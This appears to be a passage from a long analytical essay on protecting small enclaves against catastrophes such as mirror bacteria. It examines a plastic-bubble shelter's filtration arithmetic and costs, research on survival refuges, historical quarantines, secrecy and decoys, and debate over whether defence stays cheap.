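He starts with the highest outdoor microbe count he could find, about 10 million (10^7) per cubic metre during dust storms, and assumes that mirror bacteria stay at that level all year. Four people each receive 40 cubic metres of air a day, twice what he thinks they need. Together they use about 58,000 cubic metres a year, which he rounds up to 100,000 (10^5). The air entering the filters therefore carries 10^12 microbes a year.

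Horn accepts a 1 percent chance that one microbe gets in, so the average number of entries must be 0.01 a year:

10^5 × 10^7 × leakage = 0.01

The shelter can therefore let in only one microbe in 100 trillion (10^−14), which requires 14 log reductions, each a tenfold cut. The rounding leaves enough margin for six people instead of four.

If the outside air contains 10^7 microbes per cubic metre, this limit lets the shelter admit only one cubic millimetre of unfiltered air in a year.

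If the outdoor air were cleaner, averaging 10,000 microbes per cubic metre, 11 logs would be enough to meet the standard. But if vegetation died and the soil eroded, dust storms could become more common and raise the requirement. A ten-year stay requires one log more than a one-year stay.

Horn's air supply also looks too small to keep carbon dioxide down. A person breathes out roughly 20 litres of the gas an hour. With 40 cubic metres of fresh air a day, it would settle at about 1.2 percent of the air inside, more than twice a common workplace limit of 0.5 percent. Tripling the air supply would fix this and add only half a log to the filtering requirement, though the shelter would need a bigger fan.

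The assumption that one microbe is fatal matters much more. Some of Horn's readers pointed out that antibiotics such as trimethoprim and sulfa drugs have no left- or right-handed form, so they should still work against mirror bacteria. Chemists could also make mirror versions of other antibiotics. These readers expected the bacteria to grow slowly because they could use few nutrients, and thought the food supply was in greater danger. If they are right, a shelter could work with far fewer logs. A stock of suitable antibiotics would be a useful second defence in any case, because a leaking filter would not affect it.

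### Filters in series

No single filter comes close to 14 logs, but several in a row might. Evidence comes from the American nuclear weapons industry, which had to remove plutonium dust from the air leaving its factories. Gonzales, Elder and colleagues (1976), in *Performance of Multiple HEPA Filters Against Plutonium Aerosols*, sent this kind of dust through three high-efficiency (HEPA) filters in a row at Los Alamos and measured how much passed each one. The dust's radioactivity let them detect even tiny amounts.

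Filters later in the row were less effective. Among the better filters, at full air flow, the first let through an average of 8 particles per million and the third 71. Each filter removes the particles that are easiest to catch, so those that reach the next one are harder to catch. At half flow, the third filter let through 740 per million, possibly because it was damaged in shipping or installation.

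Even at the highest average penetration for each filter, all three together let through no more than about one particle in a trillion, a 12-log reduction. At the worst single measurement for each, they let through about one in 70 billion, a reduction of nearly 11 logs. Horn cites these results as an average of 12 logs and a worst case of 10.

The 14-log figure is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. If a fourth filter performed as badly as the worst one tested, letting through one particle in 730, the row would reach 14.9 logs on average but only 13.7 in the worst case. A fifth filter of the same quality would raise the worst case above 16. Horn estimates that removing one filter would save less than 5 percent of the shelter's cost, so adding one should be cheap too.

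Air leaking around the filters is a bigger worry. Gonzales and colleagues excluded such leaks and warned that good installation was essential. If the seal around a filter lets a thousandth of the air past, that stage provides at most 3 logs, however good the filter material is. Five such stages could still reach nearly 15 logs, because air that leaks past one filter still has to get past the next stage. But a gap that let air bypass the whole row would be a common-cause failure, and extra filters would not help.

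Horn tries to keep unfiltered air out by putting the filter duct inside the shelter, with the fan at its inner end. The fan pulls air through the filters, so the pressure in the duct is lower than in the room. If the duct wall leaks, it draws in clean air from the room. Unfiltered air could still slip past a filter's seal, so he relies on industrial housings with certified leakage limits.

### Keeping the bubble inflated

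The fan also keeps the pressure inside the bubble higher than outside, so air flows out through any small hole. With a difference of 25 pascals (about a four-thousandth of normal air pressure), the air can leave at around 6 metres a second, and a microbe would have to move against that flow to get in.

Horn found no experiment that tested this at 14 logs. He asked a professor of cleanroom engineering, who thought not even one particle could enter through the walls of a pressurised room. Horn also calculated that the chance of a particle getting through a hole half a millimetre wide and two millimetres long was practically zero. However, his calculations did not properly account for turbulence, according to a note in *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, another version of his proposal.

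Wind can overcome the pressure inside. The pressure it exerts on a surface is approximately:

P = ½ × ρ × v²

Here ρ is the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and v is the wind speed in metres per second. Gusts of 13 metres per second (29 miles per hour) are common and produce about 100 pascals of pressure. Horn therefore puts the bubble inside a garage, barn or warehouse, which takes the force of the wind and can itself be quite leaky.

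Power cuts and large tears are harder to deal with. One reader described a scenario in which a battery failure stops the fan, and bacteria then enter through tiny holes and kill everyone. Horn proposes backup power, manual controls and plastic in which holes do not spread. Hotels already use the same kind of bubble in places as different as Iceland and the Wadi Rum desert. This is good evidence that it stays up, but not that it keeps out all outside air, because guests would not notice a cubic millimetre getting in.

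### Water, waste and the airlock

Water could be dirtier than air. Horn expects water downstream of sewage or rotting carcasses to contain up to 100 million microbes per millilitre, or 10^11 per litre. He thinks heat can reduce this by at least 10 logs (a factor of 10^10), which would leave at most about ten microbes per litre. Six people drinking three litres a day each would need a reduction of nearly 17 logs to keep the year's risk at 1 percent.

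He recommends an old aquifer instead, because surface water can take more than a century to reach one. His price for the water system does not include the well. For a one-year stay, the residents could store drinking water before the outside became contaminated. Six people would need less than seven cubic metres, plus water for washing.

The shelter may produce 50 litres of waste a day, which has to leave without letting anything back in. Bubbles can carry microbes up a waste pipe, and bacteria can grow along its wall against the flow. High-security laboratories have systems to prevent this, but Horn says copying them is "by no means straightforward".

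He thinks the entrance may be the weakest part of the shelter. The best precedent he found was germ-free laboratory animals, which researchers move between cages through tunnels sterilised with hydrogen peroxide vapour. People might use similar tunnels to reach a vehicle or another shelter.

If two cubic metres of outside air enter the airlock with a returning resident, they bring in 20 million microbes. The vapour and fresh air must then reduce the number of live microbes by more than 9 logs to leave only a 1 percent chance that one survives. With one trip a week at that standard, the chance of at least one surviving over a year would be about 41 percent. Residents who stayed inside would be much safer than any who kept going out for supplies.

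### An hour outside

Horn writes that an hour outside would require "only" 7 logs of protection, but by his own rule it should be about 9. A person breathes roughly 0.8 cubic metres of air in an hour, which would contain 8 million microbes. With 7 logs of protection, the chance of inhaling at least one would be 56 percent. Keeping that chance to 1 percent takes 8.9 logs.

The best protective suits he found have a protection factor of 50,000 (4.7 logs). Someone wearing one in the assumed dust storm would inhale about 170 microbes in an hour. The suit would keep the risk to 1 percent only if the outdoor air contained fewer than about 600 mirror bacteria per cubic metre, roughly 17,000 times fewer than in the storm. Trips might be possible on days when the air was that clean, if residents could measure it without going outside.

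### What the parts cost

The next table gives Horn's prices for one shelter. The filters and ducts provide nearly all the protection from the outside air but make up only 8 percent of the total price.

| Part | Cost | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 | Supplier's quote |
| Plastic bubble | $10,300 | Supplier's quote |
| Water system, without a well | $4,000 | His own estimate |
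| Waste system | $2,000 | His own estimate |
| Solar power and batteries | $12,000 | His model of a site on Spain's Mediterranean coast |
| Food for six people for a year | $7,200 | An expert, using current shop prices |
| One protective suit | $2,000 | Online prices |
| Hydrogen peroxide generator | $5,000 | Online prices |
| Total | $46,400 | |

The addition is correct, and dividing by six gives $7,733 per person. However, the quote is for a comfortable bubble for up to four people, and Horn assumes that a plainer one for six would cost the same. With four residents and less food, the price rises to $11,000 per person. With six residents and a suit for everyone, it is $9,400.

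These figures cover only materials and leave out labour, furniture, heating and cooling, the well, and the building around the bubble. The bubble and its air, water and waste systems cost about $20,000, but Horn planned to sell the first version of the basic structure for $39,000. At that price, the full set of equipment would cost $62,800 for four people, or $15,700 each.

Critics also objected to calling the proposal cost-effective. Horn agreed that adding up the cost of materials could not show that it was, because a shelter's value depends on how much it reduces the risk, and he had not tried to estimate that.

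Lowering the standard would save little. Horn expects a regular air cleaner and some sealant to provide up to 3 to 5 logs very cheaply. Beyond that, people need the bubble, and the price stays fairly flat up to 13 to 16 logs. A cheaper shelter would therefore have to do without the bubble.

### Sealing an ordinary house

*Surviving Mirror Life*, a manual by someone who has worked on air leaks in about 2,000 American buildings, takes that cheaper route. With at least two weeks' warning, residents would seal their house, fit a large filter and run a heating fan to raise the pressure inside. The manual suggests 25 pascals for most houses and a filter that removes 99.999 percent of fine particles (5 logs).

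The first difficulty is moving enough air. In tests at a pressure difference of 50 pascals, an average older house in the north-eastern United States leaks about 6,800 cubic metres an hour. At 25 pascals it would leak around 4,300, and careful sealing might reduce that to 2,900. Domestic heating and cooling fans move between 1,400 and 3,400 cubic metres an hour before the filter reduces the flow. Only the more powerful fans would be enough, so some families would have to seal off a few rooms. Modern low-energy houses leak far less and would be much easier to pressurise.

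The second difficulty is that a person behind a 5-log filter would still inhale about 2,000 mirror bacteria a day in Horn's dust storm. To keep the risk to a family of four behind that filter at 1 percent over a year, the outdoor air could contain only about one mirror bacterium per 29 cubic metres. Sealing a house makes sense if the outdoor air is nearly clean or if infection takes many bacteria, but it is not a substitute for 14 logs of protection.

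### The price of an enclave and the price of a population

Laboratories at biosafety level 4, the strictest standard, indicate what more solid buildings would cost. Their workers wear suits supplied with air, and the buildings filter and sterilise whatever leaves. These laboratories cost about $700 to $1,200 per square foot. At 100 square feet per person, roughly the size of a small bedroom, a shelter built to this standard would cost $70,000 to $120,000 per person, or 9 to 16 times the price of a place in the bubble.

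The table multiplies out both options.

| People protected | Bubbles needed | Materials for the bubbles | Laboratory-standard space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | $7.7 million | $70–120 million |
| 1 million | 167,000 | $7.7 billion | $70–120 billion |
| 340 million (United States) | 57 million | $2.6 trillion | $24–41 trillion |

A thousand people could afford the bubbles if they were fairly rich or had a generous donor. The town of 2,000 in the earlier example had $25 million to spend, and the bubbles would cost it about $15.5 million. It could not afford laboratory-standard rooms, which would cost $140 million or more.

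Bubbles for the whole United States would cost about twice the official estimate for Golden Dome, or roughly a month of the country's economic output. A government might spend that much once the danger was obvious, but probably not on a hypothetical organism. The laboratory option would cost nine to sixteen months of output. Even with years of warning, a rich country could build on that scale only by mobilising its economy as it would for a world war. Mass production might cut the price severalfold, but greenhouses of the same standard would raise it again, because feeding one person takes thousands of square feet.

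The price per person in the table is the same for a small group as for a country, but the small group has two advantages. It can buy 167 bubbles from existing suppliers without affecting the market, whereas a country would need 57 million bubbles and, at five filters per bubble, 285 million filters. It can also choose a mild, sunny place where the power system is cheap, while a country has to protect people where they live or move them.

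If every shelter met the 1 percent standard, about 3.4 million Americans would still die in the first year, compared with an average of ten people in an enclave of 1,000. Horn's practical target is much lower than his design standard. He would count it a success if 70 percent of shelters worked in a real crisis. At that rate, materials would cost about $11,000 per survivor, and 300 of the enclave's residents would die.

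Dividing the enclave into small shelters matters more here than making each one stronger. With 167 bubbles at 14 logs, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one fails during the year, but each failure kills six people. A single building for 1,000 people would take in 167 times as much air as one bubble, so with the same filters it would have the same 81 percent chance of an entry, and that entry could kill everyone. Reducing the building's risk to 1 percent would take more than 16 logs.

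The record of the strictest laboratories supports this. They have had about one accident for every few hundred person-years of work. A thousand people living in such a building could therefore expect several accidents a year, although most accidents do not infect anyone. Separate bubbles would contain the damage as long as the residents didn't visit one another.

The bubbles are cheap partly because they only have to keep out contamination that nobody is aiming at them. An attacker targeting the residents could cut the plastic, so an enclave with enemies nearby would also have to pay for guards, stronger walls or secrecy.

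### Testing and production

Horn planned to build the first unit in early 2025 and check whether it held a steady pressure while people used it. Since then, there seems to be no published test of a complete shelter at 14 logs and no public record of sales. *Surviving Mirror Life* calls for possibly urgent field tests of the simpler method for houses.

Testing the whole shelter at once would be very difficult. Even if engineers filled the outside air with a billion harmless particles per cubic metre, a hundred times Horn's dust-storm figure, they would have to run the shelter for a year to expect a single one to get through a 14-log defence, and then find that particle among the dust that people shed indoors. Horn proposes testing the filters, the walls and the pressure separately with harmless dust. These tests can show that each part works, but the 14-log figure would still have to be calculated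 by multiplying their results.

Manufacturing mistakes could matter more than design errors. Each shelter would need its own checks for leaks, steady pressure and filter performance before anyone relied on it, and a rushed manufacturer might skip them. Horn would still use the shelters in an emergency without complete tests, because people would otherwise have no protection.

He would like governments to keep production plans up to date and build thousands of shelters only if the threat becomes real, which costs far less than buying them in advance. One reader objected that people might by then be fighting over supplies or trying to flee releases in several cities at once. A small enclave can avoid that risk by buying its shelters early, but it would have to inspect them regularly, since plastic can weaken along its folds and seals can harden in storage.

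## Checking that the enclave outlasts the attack

A shelter that keeps out every microbe on its first day can still fail months later if a fan breaks, the food runs out or somebody opens the door too soon. A small group of researchers has studied what a refuge would need for the community inside to survive a global catastrophe. Most of them care more about whether humanity would recover than about how many people a refuge saves, but an enclave meant only to keep its own residents alive has to meet much the same conditions.

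Their designs differ a good deal. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with a way to watch the surface and block the entrance. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, proposes underground shelters that about 150 people would occupy at all times. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, prefer nuclear submarines. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, consider complete isolation from the Earth's surface ideal, whether underground, under water or in space. Others would rely on islands.

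Taken together, their work suggests seven conditions for survival:

1. The enclave closes before the attack reaches it.
2. Its supplies last longer than the hazard.
3. The residents can repair everything vital without parts from outside.
4. There are enough people, with the right skills.
5. They keep order among themselves.
6. They have a habitable place to return to.
7. The attacker cannot find them, cannot reach them or does not come back.

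Failing any one of these conditions can be enough to lose the enclave. If it has a 90 percent chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all seven is 48 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 21 percent. The enclave's chance of surviving also can't exceed its chance of meeting the least likely condition. If it has a 30 percent chance of keeping order, its chance of surviving is at most 30 percent, however good its filters are.

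### Closing in time

The clearest evidence for closing early comes from the influenza pandemic of 1918. From 23 November, American Samoa made everyone on arriving ships wait five days before landing. This appears to have kept the virus out until 1920, and even then the territory of about 8,000 people recorded no deaths from it (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008, *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*). Neighbouring Western Samoa lost 19 to 22 percent of its population, a toll made worse by shortages of food and medical help. The same rate in American Samoa would have killed at least 1,500 people.

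Three other Pacific jurisdictions had strict seven-day quarantines. Continental Australia kept influenza out until January 1919, Tasmania until that August and New Caledonia until July 1921. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers who seemed healthy, and about 5 percent of Fiji's population and 19 percent of Tahiti's died. The virus may have weakened over time, which would have helped the places it reached last, but McLeod and colleagues had too little data to be sure.

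Slow ships made these quarantines easier because an outbreak on board had often ended before the ship reached port, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*. Even so, *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic, reports that most countries that tried maritime quarantine in 1918 failed because they started too late or let in infected people who had no symptoms yet. By 2009 commercial flights reached every Pacific island territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* says this made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them.

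The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that closing borders can still work. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared age-adjusted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, in 193 countries and territories in 2020 and 2021. Islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, while other places had 194. Five governments explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. These places had slightly fewer deaths than expected, at −2 per 100,000, compared with 167 elsewhere. Longer border closures were associated with fewer excess deaths on islands but not in other places. That association weakened when Boyd and colleagues adjusted for government corruption, so good administration may explain part of the success.

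However, *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* found no significant fall in new cases after 47 complete border closures by island countries. But cases on those islands were already rising when the borders closed, so many of them had probably closed too late to keep the virus out.

A good location doesn't guarantee a quick decision to close the borders. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states as possible refuges before COVID-19 had reached most countries. A later ranking, based on 14 factors and summarised by Newswise, put Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba at the top. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) compared the ten best-rated islands using estimates of COVID-19 deaths up to January 2022. New Zealand had 1.5 deaths per 100,000 people and Japan had 56, but Trinidad and Tobago, also in the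 top ten, had 340, more than the United States with 299. Boyd and Wilson had listed the speed of border closure as a subject for further study.

Baum and Adams look most closely at China and Western Australia, neither of which is an island. China has land borders with 14 countries, and Western Australia kept exporting iron ore. Both were "open" refuges, which keep some contact with the outside and suppress the resulting outbreaks. That takes a large organisation. When two people brought the virus over the border from Myanmar, Chinese officials tested more than 280,000 residents. The Omicron variant then spread too fast for this approach. Western Australia reopened in March 2022, once most of its people were vaccinated, while Shanghai went into a lockdown so strict that food ran short. An enclave of 2,000 people has no such organisation, so it would do better to let nobody in.

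Even that may not be enough if the infection is already inside. In 1969, six of the twelve men at a British Antarctic base developed colds after 17 weeks without outside contact. In the southern summer of 2021–22, about two-thirds of the 25 people at Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station caught COVID-19, although all were vaccinated and had been tested and quarantined on the way.

Jebari objects to Hanson's empty refuges because people who run to a shelter after the alarm may carry a slow-acting microbe in with them. The shelter he proposes always has people inside, and newcomers spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. The residents would change every year or so. Suppose a pathogen spreads unnoticed for six months. If a twelfth of the residents are replaced each month, about half of them will have arrived since the release. If everyone changes on the same day once a year, there is an even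 chance that the whole group entered before the release. With two such shelters whose changeover days are six months apart, one group would always have been inside since before the release.

### Supplies and spare parts

How long an enclave has to stay shut depends on the hazard. Fallout may require weeks, and a pandemic a year or more. The 1918 influenza reached New Caledonia more than two and a half years after the quarantine began. The table shows how long several existing and proposed refuges could last. The first three rows come from Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), the fourth from Turchin and Green, and the last from Jebari.

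| Refuge | Time it can stay closed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear submarine on patrol | A little over 3 months | Food |
| Swiss communal shelter | 4.5 months | Food and fuel |
| Shelter sold by the American company Vivos | 1 year | Food |
| Ohio-class submarine carrying supplies instead of missiles | 5 years | Food and dock repairs |
| Jebari's proposed shelter | A few decades | Life of its nuclear reactor |

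The submarine figure assumes that supplies replace the 24 missiles on an Ohio-class boat. The missiles weigh 59 tons each, so removing them frees 1,416 tons. If each of the 155 crew uses 5 kilograms of food and other supplies a day, that lasts five years. The same weight of dry rice would last more than 40 years at 600 grams per person a day, but Turchin and Green think five years is about the longest a submarine could go without a dock, because of corrosion, marine growth on the hull and breakdowns. The longest known submerged patrol is far shorter. Submarines also use up chemicals to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

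Growing food avoids the storage problem, but indoor farms need a great deal of electricity, which is why Jebari wants a reactor. Baum and colleagues suggest making food chemically, which takes less energy than growing plants under lamps but may be unpleasant to eat. All the energy used underground ends up as heat. Rock also gets about 25°C warmer with each kilometre of depth, so a deep shelter would have to get rid of its heat through groundwater, pipes or ice.

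Planners tend to account for food but overlook spare parts. If a pump fails every two years on average, an enclave that has to stay closed for five years should expect 2.5 failures. If those failures happen at random, three spare pumps are enough only 76 percent of the time, while six are enough 99 percent of the time. With 20 different vital parts that fail at the same rate, six spares of each would leave only a 75 percent chance of never running out of any of them, and eight of each would raise that to 98 percent. Using the same model of pump for air, water and waste would help more than storing more spares, although a design fault in that model could then stop all three.

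Engineers build in a margin to allow for what they have not foreseen. Jebari gives the example of a bridge that could carry 100 tons but has a posted limit of 50 or even 10. An enclave planned for a one-year pandemic could likewise store two years of food.

### Enough people, and order among them

Estimates of the smallest group that could carry on alone vary. About 70 people are thought to have founded the populations of Polynesia and of the Americas, and Hanson uses 100 as a working minimum. Turchin and Green cite a rule of thumb from ecology: 50 breeding adults to avoid the worst effects of inbreeding, and 500 to adapt over the long term. A submarine crew of 155 would meet only the first threshold. Frozen sperm, eggs or embryos would help a small group if someone could still use them. The balance between the sexes also matters. The American government's bunker at Mount Weather was originally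 for men only, and few women serve on submarines.

An enclave that expects to rejoin other survivors can be much smaller. It needs people who can run it, such as a doctor, an electrician and somebody who can grow food, with at least two of each in case one dies.

The researchers disagree more about what the residents should know. Jebari would send them out with solar panels, manufacturing equipment and technical manuals, so that they could rebuild industry without easily mined coal and oil. Hanson thinks machines would soon break down and most books would be of little use to 100 people. He would fill a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, perhaps taking turns to keep their skills fresh. He may be right about 100 people alone in the world, but a group with thousands of other survivors nearby would probably find the solar panels more useful.

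Keeping order may be harder than feeding everyone. People cooperate partly because they expect to need one another later, and Hanson points out that this incentive weakens when people are unsure they have a future. In his main illustration, only one in fifty of the people alive just after a disaster survives the social collapse that follows. He calls that part of his model speculative.

In the best-known trial of a sealed community, Biosphere 2, eight volunteers lived in a glass complex in Arizona from 1991 to 1993. They were short of food, and oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent before the managers pumped more in. Jebari cites accounts of depression, rival factions and communication failures, and thinks hunger and low oxygen probably made them worse. The volunteers had these problems even though they could leave at any time and their families were safe. Submarine crews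 cope well with three months of confinement, but Turchin and Green concede that a crew whose relatives had mostly died would be under far greater strain.

The hardest decision is likely to be whether to open the door. Some residents will want to leave to look for relatives, or to let others in. If any of 150 people could open it, and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so rashly, there would be a 78 percent chance that somebody did. Jebari suggests requiring a majority vote, or a temporary lock triggered by a sign of global catastrophe, such as a stock-market crash. A vote protects the group from one desperate person but not from a rumour that everyone believes. Jebari thinks nobody yet knows which rule would work, and would use the first years of occupation to find out. Hanson also wants trials that isolate people near a refuge for long periods to see whether they could return to a simple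 way of life.

### A place to return to

If the outside never recovers, a refuge only postpones the loss. Beckstead counts severe climate change and nearby supernovae among the disasters that would have this effect. Turchin and Green would add any disaster that badly damages the natural world for more than 10 to 50 years. A cobalt bomb, a proposed nuclear weapon that would spread radioactive cobalt-60, might also have this effect. Cobalt-60's radioactivity halves every 5.3 years, so it takes about 53 years to fall a thousandfold, far longer than the food in any existing shelter would last. Beckstead found no public record that anyone had built such a bomb, and thinks it unlikely that one could spread the material evenly enough to kill everybody.

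Geography can help with the return. After a large nuclear war, smoke could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, think some island nations in the Southern Hemisphere might survive this and help others recover. Turchin and Green propose giving each refuge submarine an uninhabited "port island" with a dock, stores and fertile soil.

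Contact with people outside can help an enclave, but it can also bring in disease. When measles first reached isolated Pacific islands in the nineteenth century, it killed up to a quarter of the population, according to *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*. So many adults fell ill at once that few could look after the sick. An enclave that stayed closed for a generation could suffer a similar outbreak as soon as it began to trade, from a disease that the survivors outside hardly noticed. It should therefore plan its reopening as carefully as its closing, vaccinating its residents first if it can and then admitting a few people at a time. Baum and Adams call this the "refuge endgame" and say it needs more research.

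### Whether a new refuge adds much

Beckstead's main doubt is about building special refuges at all. He argues that a refuge matters to humanity only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. In "overkill" disasters, such as an attack by a hostile superintelligent AI, the people in the refuge die too, while in "underkill" disasters plenty of people outside survive.

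Many existing places already offer some of the protection a refuge would. Beckstead counts 59 American nuclear submarines, government bunkers in at least nine countries, and more than 100 peoples who have little contact with the rest of the world and need nothing from it. Even if only one person in 10,000 survived, about 800,000 people would remain, and a refuge with 150 residents would add almost nothing to their labour, food or skills. He can think of only two cases in which the refuge's residents might plausibly be the only survivors, a cobalt bomb and a pathogen designed to kill everyone, and he doubts both. An attacker might have to spray the most isolated peoples from the air to reach them.

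He does see one possible advantage. A refuge would have people, food, tools and skills in one place, with some organisation, while survivors elsewhere would be scattered. But survivalist communities might offer this too, and he suspects that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food would do more good.

Turchin and Green reply that engineered pandemics are a much greater danger than Beckstead allows, especially if somebody releases several pathogens at once. They also use asteroid impacts to estimate how often a refuge would make a difference. Of the impacts they consider, about 97 percent are too small for a refuge to matter, a refuge could help in 3 percent, and 0.1 percent would kill everyone anyway. Beckstead could accept those figures, since a refuge would go unused in 97 of every 100 impacts. But among the largest impacts, a refuge could help in roughly 30 for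 each one in which it could not. Attacks may follow a different pattern, because an attacker who wants no survivors will try to make the weapon large enough to kill everyone.

Cost strengthens Beckstead's case against building new shelters. Jebari bases his estimate on a $2 billion submarine, or about $13 million for each of 150 people, and allows that the shelter might cost ten times as much. The materials for Horn's plastic bubbles cost about $7,700 per person. Turchin and Green estimate that improving existing submarine patrols would cost less than converting an old submarine. They put the cost of adding women, seeds, tools and training to the patrols at $1 million to $100 million, and the cost of converting one submarine at $100 million to $1 billion.

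Whether a town should protect itself is a separate question, because its residents benefit from surviving even if 800,000 other people do too. They can reject Beckstead's test and still ask whether the protection is worth its price to them.

### The chance that at least one enclave survives

Several weak enclaves can together be much safer than one. If each of n enclaves survives independently with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A common-cause failure that destroys them all with probability c multiplies this chance by 1 − c. The table uses p = 20 percent, which is close to the chance that seven independent conditions all hold when each has an 80 percent probability.

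| Enclaves | All failures independent | With a 30% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 70% |

Once there are ten enclaves, making them more varied helps more than building others. Ten more would raise the chance from 62 to 69 percent, but halving the common-cause risk to 15 percent would raise it to 76 percent. The common cause might be a faulty batch of filters, a pathogen that outlasts every quarantine, or one contractor with a list of all the sites. A mixture of islands, submarines and bunkers would share fewer of these faults than ten copies of the best design.

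The result is very sensitive to p. Turchin and Green guess that a submarine would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of keeping its crew alive, depending on the disaster. With ten independent submarines, the chance that at least one succeeded would then be between 10 and 65 percent.

Each enclave also has to be large enough to continue by itself. If ten small enclaves each have a 20 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 89 percent. If three have to survive and find one another to make a viable population, the chance drops to 32 percent, even with no common cause of failure. In either case, a resident of any one enclave still has a 20 percent chance that it survives, and might reasonably prefer that the money be spent on making that enclave stronger.

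### When somebody is looking for it

If an attacker searches for the enclaves, they no longer fail at random, which changes the calculation. Secrecy then matters as much as strength, and it is hard to maintain. The American government built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, and kept it secret for about three decades until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. The bunker is no longer in use.

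Jebari wants the enclave's location to be a state secret, but he would also choose residents by lot and replace them every year or so, which makes the secret hard to keep. If 150 new residents arrive each year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the location, there is a 14 percent chance of a leak in the first year and a 78 percent chance within ten years. Taking residents there without telling them where they are would reduce the risk. A permanent population would also be less likely to reveal the location, though Jebari doubts that anyone would agree to spend a lifetime inside.

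A submarine is hard to target because reports of its position go out of date. Travelling quietly at 9 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within a circle of about 150,000 square kilometres one day after somebody reported its position. An island can't hide, so it has to rely on distance, defences or being of no interest to an attacker. Secrecy can be a mistake when the danger is an accidental attack. Turchin and Green suggest painting a refuge submarine yellow and having it broadcast a signal, so that no navy mistakes it for a warship. The crew could switch the signal off if hiding became safer.

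Decoys can make the search more expensive, as the plan to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters was meant to do. To use invented prices, suppose an enclave costs $10 million and a convincing empty copy costs $1 million. The attacker pays $2 million to find each site and $3 million to strike it, and every strike works.

| What the defender has | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost to destroy every enclave |
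|---|---|---|
| 10 enclaves | $100 million | $50 million |
| 14 enclaves | $140 million | $70 million |
| 10 enclaves and 40 decoys | $140 million | $250 million |
| The same, if the attacker can check each site for $200,000 | $140 million | $140 million |
| The same, after somebody leaks the list of enclaves | $140 million | $30 million |

Adding an enclave costs the defender $2 for each extra dollar it makes the attacker spend, while adding a decoy costs 20 cents. If the attacker can check sites cheaply before striking, a decoy costs about 45 cents per dollar, which is still good value. If a satellite can tell decoys from real enclaves at no extra cost, the decoys are worthless. A decoy for an inhabited enclave therefore needs warmth, lights, rubbish and deliveries, which could easily cost more than the building.

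An attacker that can't tell the sites apart also has to strike nearly all of them. If it can afford to strike only 30 of the 50 sites, it has a 0.3 percent chance of destroying all ten enclaves. The chance rises to 31 percent with 45 strikes and 100 percent with 50. The defender can therefore look safe until the attacker's budget is close to the full $250 million, when the risk of losing every enclave rises steeply.

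A longer attack also gives the attacker more time to find the enclaves. If each hidden enclave has a 10 percent chance per year of being found and destroyed, the chance that at least one of ten survives is 99 percent after ten years but only 35 percent after thirty. Storing thirty years of food would therefore be of little use unless the attacker gave up sooner or the enclaves could move.

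## Judging the arguments about whether defence will stay cheap

An enclave built now may have to protect people for decades against weapons whose prices nobody can know yet. Optimists expect defence to stay affordable because the balance between offence and defence has rarely shifted for long, because defenders adapt, or because advanced AI will help defenders too. Critics point out that even a short period of weakness can be fatal, which matters more to an enclave than to a large country.

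### Whether the balance has been stable

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technology and economics, argues that the offence-defence balance has stayed fairly steady through every technological revolution since 1400. His main evidence is the share of the world's population killed in war each year. It has mostly varied between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people, with almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers.

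Tabarrok finds the same stability in computing and biology. Computing power costs about a ten-millionth of what it did in the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware do not endanger a large share of the online economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. He suggests the balance stays steady because attackers must also defend themselves. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that helps only with attack or only with defence may not change who wins.

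O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths do not measure the balance between offence and defence. Theorists expect more wars when attacking is easy but longer ones when defending is easy, and a long war can kill more people. In the First World War, the death rate was among the highest on Tabarrok's chart even though defenders usually held their trenches. Changes in territory might be a better measure, because successful conquest leaves fewer and larger states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while O'Keefe is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent. This measure is imperfect too, because states have also grown by settlement, purchase and voluntary union.

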